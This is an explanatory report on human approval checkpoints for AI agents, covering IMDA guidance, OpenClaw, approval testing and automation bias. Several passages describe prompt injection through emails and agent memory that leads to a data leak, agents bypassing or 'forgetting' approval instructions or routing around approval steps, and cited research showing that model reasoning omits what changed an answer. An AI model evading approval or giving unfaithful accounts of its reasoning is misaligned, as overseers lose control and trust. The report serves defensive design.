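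The director does not review mistakes that fit within the limits. Suppose she allows $50,000 for expenses. If genuine expenses come to $20,000, the agent could also accept $30,000 of false claims, as long as each one was in an eligible category and within its cap. An employee who submitted the same taxi receipt twice might be paid twice, so someone would still need to check a sample of the claims.

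A mistake in the mandate could be worse. If the director enters the wrong contribution rate, the hardware will enforce it for every employee. Before signing, she should compare the terms with last month's and ask someone to explain any difference.

Terminal 3 also keeps salaries, identity numbers and bank details inside the secure hardware, so the agent never receives them and an attacker who manipulated it could not make it reveal them. The agent works with reference codes and general reasons for any problem, such as a claim in the wrong category. It also cannot notice when somebody's salary has tripled by mistake, so the software in the secure area would need its own check for that.

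### How GovTech reduced the number of requests

After the first phase of introducing coding agents to its staff, GovTech let users choose to use sandboxes built into their computers' operating systems. An agent can run some commands inside a sandbox without asking each time, because the operating system limits what those commands can affect. IMDA says the purpose was to reduce the "cognitive load" on the people approving commands.

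Using sandboxes to reduce approval requests is sensible, because a developer gains little by approving a command that cannot reach anything outside a test folder. The benefit is plausible, but GovTech has not published how many requests the sandboxes removed or whether they let any additional mistakes through.

A sandbox justifies fewer approvals only if it is properly isolated. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), which applies the framework to an agent platform called OpenClaw, warns that basic containers may not provide enough isolation. Containers separate programs but share parts of the underlying operating system, so an attacker may be able to escape from one. Isolation also doesn't improve the code an agent writes, so a developer who lets an agent experiment freely in a sandbox should still review the result before it goes into a live system.

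### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enough

The importer could try to create a checkpoint by adding a sentence to the agent's instructions: "Always ask the finance manager before paying more than $2,000." This is a prompt-layer control, which works only if the model follows the instruction. The importer could instead configure the payment software to block any larger payment until the finance manager approves it. This system-level control works even if the model ignores its instructions.

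In its OpenClaw case study of 14 May 2026, IMDA recommends system-level controls, especially for high-stakes and irreversible actions. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that takes instructions through chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can read files, draft emails and run code. Its settings can include an instruction to seek approval, but IMDA warns that the agent may bypass or "forget" this instruction.

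The weakness arises because the model reads its instructions together with everything else in the task. In a long task, a rule given at the start may have less influence by the end. An attacker can also put competing instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, and OpenClaw's memory can preserve them for later sessions. In IMDA's example, one stored instruction tells the agent to gather financial data in one place, and another tells it to export any combined data to an outside location. Each looks harmless alone, but together they cause a data leak when the agent next prepares a financial report.

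Prompts also vary between users. One employee may write "ask before large payments" and another may forget to mention payments. IMDA points out that an organisation can define a system-level rule once and enforce it consistently. Two weeks after the case study, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) repeated the advice on system-level approval in its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), and also suggested that individuals use such controls for their own agents.

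The approval software has to be somewhere the agent cannot alter it. IMDA says this explicitly about the controls that shut an agent down, restrict its outgoing connections and record its actions. The same reasoning applies to approvals, since agents have sometimes worked around an approval step in order to finish a task. A deployer has several places to put the control:

- **In the tool.** The payment software itself can require approval.
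- **At the connection.** Many agents reach other systems through an MCP server, which can filter and log what passes through it. MSD is adding software that enforces its policies at a central gateway, and will not enable its highest levels of autonomy until this is in place.
- **Where the system keeps passwords and keys.** IMDA recommends giving OpenClaw only a placeholder, which a separate service replaces with the real credential for each request. That service could also withhold the credential until a person approves.

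The deployer has to put a checkpoint on every route to the action. If the importer puts one on its payment tool but also gives the agent a browser and the bank password, the agent can pay the invoice through the bank's website. The software must also confirm who is approving. OpenClaw often accepts instructions from anyone in a connected Slack channel, so a "yes" typed there could come from a colleague with no authority over payments, or from an intruder.

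System-level controls work best for things that software can define exactly, such as amounts and account numbers. IMDA acknowledges that model-based safeguards can be the most effective when a risk is hard to express as a fixed rule, as with the wording of an email. A deployer can combine the two, so that a model flags doubtful emails and ordinary software holds them until a person approves them.

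### What happens when nobody answers

In Version 1.5, IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when the approver is asleep, on holiday or unable to connect. For example, if the importer's agent requests approval for a payment while the finance manager is on a flight, the payment should wait until she or an authorised deputy responds.

If the software treated silence as approval, the checkpoint would stop working whenever the approver was away, and a fraudster could exploit this by sending invoices before a public holiday. Treating silence as refusal also has a cost, but often a much smaller one. The importer might pay a $50 late fee on a genuine bill, compared with losing $18,000 to a fraudster.

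Waiting for approval is sometimes the dangerous choice. Stability Solutions, a company that builds blockchain systems, uses agents around the clock to monitor its network and resolve problems. If such an agent detected an intruder at 3 a.m., a rule that blocked every response until morning could make the damage worse. A deployer could decide beforehand that the agent may disconnect one affected machine, because staff can easily reconnect it, but may not delete anything. The agent would be acting on advance approval, and the default refusal would still apply to everything else.

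The deployer also needs to decide how long a request remains valid. If the agent proposes a timber purchase on Friday and the finance manager approves it on Monday, the price may have changed. The software should recheck the important details and make a new request if any of them differ.

### Whether the agent's explanation can be trusted

An approver will often want to know why the agent proposed an action. Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. IMDA warns that this text is not like human reasoning and may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

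It cites Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which tested two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%, so a person who read the reasoning usually would not have learned what had changed the answer.

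These percentages show that a plausible explanation can omit the real cause. The importer's agent might explain that it is paying the timber merchant because the invoice matches an order, without mentioning that the email described the payment as urgent. If the urgency made the agent skip a check, the finance manager would not learn this from the explanation. A deployer cannot use the percentages to predict how often its own agent's explanations will be wrong, because newer models may do better or worse and answering test questions is different from paying invoices.

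An agent's written reasoning can still help testers. Google and several Singapore agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. The agent often included personal details the application did not need, and its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes considered them relevant or assumed it had to include everything it received. IMDA says such findings could help developers write more specific instructions. If the agent's behaviour changes when a tester changes the instructions, that is some evidence that the explanation was right, but an approver with two minutes to decide on a payment has no time to run this test.

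Approvers should therefore give more weight to claims they can check. An engineer can compare CodeBuddy's explanation of a command with the code, but an agent's account of its own motives is much harder to verify. For the importer, "this account number is new" is a better basis for a decision than "I have carefully verified this supplier", particularly if the first statement comes from the accounting software and the second from the agent.

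### Whether a confidence score helps

IMDA suggests a confidence score as one useful detail to include in a request. It does not say how to calculate the score, and cites no evidence that approvers make better decisions when they see one. A score is useful only if it corresponds to how often the agent is right. Suppose the importer reviews 200 invoices that the agent matched to orders with 95% confidence, and finds that 30 of the matches were wrong. The agent was right only 85% of the time, so the score would have made the finance manager too trusting.

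Even an accurate score can mislead if the approver misunderstands what it measures. The agent may be 98% confident that the $18,000 invoice matches an order, and be correct, because the fraudster copied a genuine order. The score doesn't cover who owns the bank account, but a green "98%" beside the payment could easily look like a judgement on the whole transaction. The request should say "98% confident that this invoice matches order 417" and show separately that nobody has verified the account.

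Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, ties its scores to more specific checks. Its agent answers security questionnaires, and a separate language model checks whether each answer addresses the question and agrees with the documents the agent found. Other measures compare the answer with those documents. If the answer does not pass within three attempts, the system stops. These checks give a reviewer better grounds for trust than a score the agent assigns itself, although the second model can also make mistakes.

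Cyber Sierra also found that early versions of the agent sometimes relied on expired documents. Such confidence scores could miss this problem, because an answer can agree perfectly with an expired policy. The company dealt with it by recording each document's version and expiry date and giving the agent only current documents. A deployer that finds a common cause of error should likewise fix it directly if it can, since a lower confidence score would only pass the problem to the approver.

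### Testing the approval step

A deployer can test much of this before trusting an agent with real money. IMDA recommends checking whether an agent sends actions for approval when it should. In the OpenClaw case study, IMDA adds that testers should also attempt forbidden actions and see what happens after a person refuses a request. In IMDA's example, when a tester asks OpenClaw to "clean up the folder", the agent should show which files it intends to delete and wait for approval.

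The importer could set up a copy of its accounts with a pretend bank and try the following:

- Submit invoices for $1,999 and $2,001, to check that the limit works.
- Submit an invoice with a changed bank account, and see whether the request shows the change.
- Reject a payment, then check that the agent does not make it by another route.
- Approve a payment and alter the amount before the software sends it. The software should ask again.
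- Leave a request unanswered overnight, to confirm that the payment does not go through.
- Put a large payment at the end of a long task, in case the agent no longer follows an earlier instruction to ask.

One successful test proves little if the checkpoint depends on a prompt. If the agent fails to request approval for one in every 50 large payments, a single test would miss the problem 98% of the time, and the importer would need about 150 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A system-level rule should give the same result each time, so testers can spend more effort looking for other ways the agent could take the same action. Testers should still check that the rule is active, even if it has been configured. IMDA notes that other settings in a system can prevent a policy from taking effect.

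IMDA's October 2026 starter kit offers a more general method. According to CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats*, a deployer identifies the risks, designs realistic tests, analyses the logs, and continues to monitor and retest the system. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit includes checks on whether agents respect their permissions and whether safeguards work as expected. Approval is one of those safeguards, though neither article mentions a test specifically for it.

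The kit's emphasis on an agent's steps as well as its result is particularly useful for approvals. Suppose the importer's agent pays the correct supplier the correct amount, and the finance manager approves the payment. A tester who looked only at the result would find no problem. But the log might show that the payment left at 10:02 and the approval arrived at 10:05, so the checkpoint did not hold the payment until it was approved.

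Testing how an agent hands a decision to a person is still fairly new. April Chin, co-head of the testing company Resaro, called it a new area in October 2025, according to Computer Weekly. Resaro is now one of five companies accredited under a programme that helps businesses find AI testers. AsiaOne reports that the accreditation lasts a year and covers specific skills, so a deployer should ask whether a company has experience with approval steps before hiring it.

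The deployer should repeat the tests when the model, the tools or the approval rules change. A firm as small as the importer may not be able to pay a specialist each time, but it can lower the approval limit to 50 cents for an hour and send itself a $1 invoice with a new account number. If the payment goes through before anyone approves it, the importer should remove the agent's bank access until the supplier fixes the problem.

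## Why human approval can become a formality

An approval step achieves little if the approver agrees to everything, even when the software works as intended. IMDA warns that asking people to oversee agents continuously can cause automation bias and alert fatigue.

If an agent has a good record, automation bias can affect even the first request of the day. Alert fatigue builds up over repeated alerts, so it can affect someone who does not trust the agent at all, such as an engineer who has dismissed 200 false alarms that morning.

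IMDA adds that approvers "may be influenced by anthropomorphic design", meaning design that makes software seem human. It gives no example, but a payment agent called Grace that writes "I've double-checked this one for you" could lead a finance manager to trust it as she would a careful colleague. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) mentions an experiment in which clinicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy did not differ. The experiment varied only the label, not how human the advice sounded, so it did not test IMDA's concern, which is plausible but unproven.

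### Why people stop checking

The simplest reason is that the agent has usually been right. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. One described examining the system's work at first, then handing tasks over once it seemed to be doing a good job. This is partly sensible, but past success is evidence only about similar tasks. The furniture importer's finance manager may have watched her agent match 500 genuine invoices and still know very little about how it will handle a forged one.

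A more reliable agent also makes each error take longer to find. Suppose the finance manager spends three minutes checking each of the 120 payments her agent proposes every month. If one payment in 200 is wrong, she does ten hours of checking for every error she could catch. If the agent improves so that only one in 1,000 is wrong, she does 50 hours, and more than eight months pass between errors on average. At $30 an hour, those 50 hours cost $1,500, which is well worth paying to stop an $18,000 fraud, but on any given day the checking will almost certainly find nothing.

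The remaining errors may also be the hardest to recognise. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a problem long known in automation research. Organisations usually adopt an automated system because it does a task better than people do, then ask the same people to check its work. Judging a prediction can be harder than making one, particularly if the system does not show how it reached its answer.

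Time and effort matter too, though researchers disagree about how much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed admitted to accepting lower quality when rushing. But according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, earlier findings on the effect of time pressure conflict, and the effect may depend on the task.

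Some approvers lack the expertise to find errors, however much time they have. IMDA gives the example of "vibe coding", where people create software by describing what they want to an agent. These users may not know enough about engineering to tell whether the code is robust, so their approval may confirm only that the program seems to run, not that it is secure.

Finally, an approver may feel the decision belongs to the machine. Green cites research in which automation reduced operators' sense of control, responsibility and moral agency. A checkpoint can make this worse, because the finance manager may assume the agent has already verified the bank account, while the engineers who built the agent assume she will.

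### Following wrong advice and missing what nobody flagged

The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues named automation bias and divided it into two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's advice although other evidence contradicts it, as when the finance manager sees that an account number is new but approves the payment because the agent recommends it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the agent pays a $900 bill twice without raising an alert and the manager never looks.

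Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found both kinds of error in a 1999 experiment that became a standard reference. They gave people a simulated flight task, with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events it did not report and followed its advice when other instruments showed it was wrong. People without the aid did better at monitoring. Green concludes that automation may replace some errors with others instead of reducing the total.

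A deployer may prevent a commission error with a clearer warning, but that cannot help with a problem that neither the agent nor the approval software has noticed. The distinction also affects how to read the research, because many experiments measure only commission errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and counted how often people switched to the AI's wrong answer. The rate was below 10% in both groups. That is fairly reassuring about commission errors, but the experiment did not measure what people overlooked when the AI gave no warning.

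Automation bias does not appear in every experiment. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their own work. A finance manager protecting her own firm's money may well be more careful than somebody paid a few dollars to label court records, so deployers should not assume that laboratory error rates apply directly to their staff.

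### Experiments on people supervising agents

More recent experiments have tested people with coding agents. After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short tasks with an agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, incorrect code that failed the visible tests in another two, and incorrect code that passed them in the other two. The researchers had told the participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

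The participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden mistakes with a usable result. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 mistakes they missed. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the mistake, compared with 10.8 minutes where they found it. An approver's statement that everything looks fine is therefore poor evidence that the work is correct.

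Knowledge of programming helped. Self-described beginners fixed about 17% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so someone who delegates work to agents every day isn't necessarily good at checking it.

The experiment also suggests that a single good result can restore misplaced trust. Participants fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Such small numbers may exaggerate the effect. Some tasks were also much harder than others, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the effect is real, an approver who becomes more careful after a visible failure may relax again after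 one success.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger experiment that tested approval requests directly. The company hired 1,053 professional testers to use its coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment. Partway through each session, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

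Alert fatigue would produce such a decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline is measured across different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random. Testers who had clicked through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. The testers were also not protecting their own code, and the company published the result to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even if developers rejected three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still approve most of them.

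Sometimes the approver makes a mistake because the request leaves out the important fact. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent had copied the full invoice records into the file. Nobody could discover this from a request that shows only the next step.

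The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
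| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than an approver who sees one bad request in 200. Even on the best screen, they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions, so a deployer that redesigns its requests should expect to reduce mistakes but not eliminate them.

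### What approval rates can and cannot show

Anthropic reports that outside the laboratory, Claude Code users accept 97% of requests for permission to take an action. Anthropic suggests that many of them click through by reflex, but the figure alone does not prove this. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are unsafe. A careful developer who rejects those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as a careless one who rejects 30 harmless requests and approves all the unsafe ones. To tell them apart, somebody has to know which requests deserved rejection, as the researchers did in the experiments.

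The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Perhaps they read plans more carefully because plans come up less often and affect the whole task. A plan is also easier to have an opinion about than a line of code, and users may reject one for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different feature first.

Many users avoid approval requests altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and attributes 105 of them partly to weaknesses in user review. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests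 in a session. In 31 cases, the request did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. According to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, automatic approval rose from 20% among new users to more than 40% among those with at least 750 sessions, and interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of the agent's turns.

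These users may have become complacent, but they may also have learned when the agent needs help. Anthropic offered another partial explanation, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Claude Code originally asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may simply have taken time to change their settings. Interrupting can be a reasonable way to supervise work that a developer can undo, but it is much less useful for a payment, because the money may have gone before anybody interrupts.

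### When a company produces more than people can review

Even conscientious reviewers can fall behind if an organisation gives them too much to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026 and analysed 196,212 pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague traditionally reviews before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer.

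When the company reached its goal after ten months, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of human reviews that included a written comment also fell, from roughly 44% to 31%. Reviews with a comment dropped from about 39% to 21% of all pull requests, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout the period, but approved about twice as many changes without comment. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, so these figures do not show how many changes were merged unread.

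Overload explains this pattern better than excessive trust in AI does. He and colleagues compared code changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Changes labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to receive a human review, and they received about 9% more human comments. Reviewers did not seem to scrutinise code less because AI had written it. They had more changes of all kinds to review, and the company chose to send many of them to automated reviewers.

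Code quality did not fall sharply. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. The old reviews may have caught fewer serious mistakes than people assumed, or the automated reviewers may have replaced them adequately. The damage may also not have appeared yet, because the researchers could not measure security holes or code that becomes difficult to maintain. The study covered one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools and did not randomly assign developers to use AI.

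Evidence from public software projects is less consistent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in projects from 224 organisations, AI-assisted changes were typically reviewed by a human less often than other changes, by 8 percentage points. About 80% of the other changes were reviewed. But the gap disappeared after weighting the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it, rather than a general habit of checking AI-written code less.

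### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green argues that unreliable oversight can be worse than useless. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. He found that the policies assumed people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, though there is little evidence that they can. Some policies called for "meaningful" oversight, but none defined it.

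He argues that a formal power to overrule the machine doesn't solve the problem because people often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges erred in the other direction, frequently overruling recommendations to release defendants and often treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's output did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong answers more.

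Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight can make a bad system seem acceptable. If officials do not trust an algorithm to make a decision, they can add a human reviewer and adopt it anyway. When it fails, they can blame the reviewer. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system matched him incorrectly. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more thorough, but holds the people who chose the system more responsible.

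The same thing could happen at the furniture importer. The managing director might worry about letting software pay bills but go ahead because the accounts clerk will approve each payment. The agent's supplier might advertise it as fully supervised. If the clerk then approved a fraudulent invoice among 300 requests in one afternoon, the director and the supplier could both blame her.

Green's evidence comes mainly from algorithms that predict or recommend, and some of an agent's actions are easier to check than a prediction. A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, but the finance manager can phone the merchant and ask for the correct account number. Green's objection is therefore strongest when the approver can rely only on what the agent reports, and weaker when the approver has an independent source and enough time to use it.

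### How far better oversight answers the objection

A defender of the framework could reply that IMDA already rejects the nominal oversight Green describes. IMDA tells deployers that some tasks do not suit agents. For other tasks, it recommends requiring approval only at significant steps, choosing approvers who know the subject, training them, and regularly auditing their decisions. This is much more demanding than adding a person who can reject an agent's actions. The evidence supports some parts of this reply better than others.

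Asking for approval less often makes sense in theory. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending that person more actions can lead to worse outcomes. Anthropic's figures fit this, since its testers did worse after many requests and its users often reject plans. But the model is not an experiment on people, and neither of Anthropic's results compares many checkpoints with few. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though its testers missed most dangerous commands. People may pay more attention when an agent seldom asks and the stakes are obvious, but this needs to be tested.

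Training probably helps, within limits. Green acknowledges that it can reduce some aspects of automation bias, but cites research showing that the bias persists even when people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28% of hidden mistakes in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from that feedback. Participants also remained about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

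Green sees promise in asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's answer. For new bank details, the importer could have the finance manager enter the account number she obtained from the merchant before the screen shows the agent's, so that she would have to look for her own evidence. This would be too slow for all 120 payments in a month, but practical for the two or three that involve a changed account.

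A manager who never audits approvals is unlikely to notice that they have become automatic, but IMDA cites no study showing that audits keep approvers attentive. Audits could even encourage pointless rejections if approvers believed their manager wanted more of them.

Green would put the burden of proof on public agencies. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain approval after public review. IMDA asks deployers to assess risks beforehand and test whether approval steps work, but leaves them to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A private company could still adopt Green's evidence requirement by testing whether its approvers can detect important mistakes before relying on their approval.

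If they cannot, he would improve the system or stop using it for that decision. Dayos has a similar rule for its riskiest IT requests, which its agent does not handle even with an engineer's approval. The importer could likewise leave changes to suppliers' bank details entirely to its staff.

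## How to tell whether approvers are still judging

An organisation can believe that people are making its decisions when they are not. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined employers who used automated recruitment tools. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them thought the tools only supported their staff, but the evidence showed they were using the tools to make decisions automatically. Deployers of agents could easily make the same mistake, since many depend on people to check the work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

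In January, IMDA asked deployers to audit their human oversight regularly and to train approvers in common failures, but did not suggest what an audit should measure. Version 1.5 suggests three things to look at:

- **Override rate** is the share of an agent's proposed actions that approvers reject or modify. IMDA warns that a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping.
- **Response time** is how long approvers take to review an action. A shorter time may be a sign of automation bias or fatigue.
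- **Outlier analysis** uses data on past decisions to find approvers who differ markedly from the norm, which may mean that their oversight is compromised.

IMDA also added that approvers should have the expertise to evaluate what the agent does. The three indicators are easy to collect, because approval software can log who decided what and when. IMDA is right to say only that they "may" signal a problem, since the figures can make a careful approver look careless, or the reverse.

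### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose two agents each make 1,000 requests, and neither approver rejects a correct action:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions proposed | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong actions the approver catches | 18 | 18 |
| **Override rate** | **1.8%** | **1.8%** |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 18% |
| Wrong actions approved | 2 | 82 |

The two override rates are identical, but Agent B's approver lets through 41 times as many errors. The reason is clear from how the rate is made up:

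**Override rate = (error rate × detection rate) + wrongful rejections**

The error rate is the share of requests that are wrong, and the detection rate is the share of those errors that the approver catches. Wrongful rejections are the share of all requests that are correct but that the approver rejects or changes. For Agent A, the sum is 2% × 90% + 0 = 1.8%, and for Agent B it is 10% × 18% + 0 = 1.8%.

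No particular override rate shows that approvers are still judging. Unless approvers reject correct requests, the rate cannot exceed the agent's error rate. If the agent got only one request in 1,000 wrong, a perfect approver would reject only that one. When the rate falls from 5% to 1% over six months, the agent may have improved or the approver may have stopped reading the requests. A sudden fall is more suspicious if nobody has changed the agent.

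The rate also counts every override equally. An approver who corrects the spelling in 30 emails will look more active than one who stops a single $18,000 fraud. ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, asks organisations to log each override and the reason for it. A deployer could use those reasons to count serious overrides separately.

In a small firm, the override rate may be too erratic to use. The furniture importer's finance manager approves 120 payments a month, so a rate of 1.8% would mean about two overrides a month. Even if she and the agent stayed the same, she would have no overrides in about one month in nine.

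Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains that the British regulator's early advice suggested flagging reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Their decisions might then count as solely automated under the GDPR, the European data protection law. This is a better test than a low rejection rate alone, because a finance manager who rejects nothing can still show a note of her phone call to the timber merchant as evidence of her review.

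Deployers also have little to compare their figures with. None of the company case studies in the framework gives an override rate or a response time. Anthropic's acceptance figures for Claude Code help little because they do not show how many requests were wrong. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of fairly artificial tasks, so it is disconnected from what organisations do. A deployer that wants to know whether 1.8% is good will have to find out how many errors its own approvers miss.

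### Checking a sample of approvals again

A deployer can check this by having a second person review some of the same requests. In the example, each approver approved 982 actions. If the second reviewer checked a random 100 of Agent B's approved actions and recognised every error, she would expect to find about eight. The deployer could then estimate that about 79 errors had passed in total and that the approver had caught roughly 19% of all errors, close to the true figure of 18%.

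For Agent A, the second reviewer would probably find no errors, which is harder to interpret. Even if a sample of 100 contained none, the approver could still have missed nearly 30 errors among the 982 approvals and caught only about 40% of all errors. To be more certain, the deployer would need a larger sample. It could also focus on the actions that matter most, for example by rechecking every payment to a changed bank account.

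The second reviewer should not know what the first one decided, and should use the original documents instead of the agent's summary. The sample should include some rejected requests, because otherwise nobody would discover wrongful rejections. The ICO recommends that the test plan state how the organisation chooses its sample, how large the sample is and how many errors it will tolerate. Setting the tolerance beforehand makes it harder for a manager to decide afterwards that, say, eight errors in 100 are acceptable.

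A second reviewer can have the same blind spots as the first. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI systems make errors in patterns that people do not detect by reviewing outputs alone. For example, the second reviewer would also need to see the agent's earlier steps to catch full invoice records hidden in an ordinary-looking file. She will usually find the mistake after the agent has acted, so re-review can improve future approvals but will not reverse a payment.

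### Placing known errors among the requests

Instead of waiting for rare mistakes, a deployer can add some deliberately, for example 50 wrong requests, without telling the approvers which ones they are. If these are as hard to recognise as real errors, Agent A's approver would catch 45 of them on average and Agent B's only 9, a difference far too large to be chance. But 50 requests are too few to reliably distinguish an approver who catches 90% of errors from one who catches 80%, since they would catch 45 and 40 on average.

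IMDA's examples of ways to audit approvers don't include planted errors or re-review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), written for Australia's industry department, recommends putting known bad outputs among the requests and tracking how many the approvers catch, along with override rates and the time spent on each decision. The ICO toolkit similarly suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information.

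#### What airports have learned

Airport security has used the method for years. While a screener examines X-ray images of passengers' bags, software adds a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to between 1% and 4% of them. When the screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without the added image; otherwise, somebody searches the bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require these tests.

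The largest body of evidence comes from a European airport. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the images also did better in the covert tests, with the odds of passing a covert test rising by nearly half for each standard deviation (a typical difference between screeners) in the image score.

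This is good evidence that placed errors can measure real detection ability, but the scores may overstate it. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the test images. Buser and colleagues suggest that some test images are unrealistically easy, and report that screeners in the earlier study by Riz à Porta and colleagues said about a third of the images looked artificial. An approver who catches 90% of placed errors may likewise catch a smaller share of real ones.

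The airport's scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the images. By the end, so many screeners scored highly that the test no longer distinguished well between them. The researchers recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. An importer that tests its finance manager with the same forged timber invoice every month will soon be unable to tell whether the manager is checking invoices carefully or just recognising that one.

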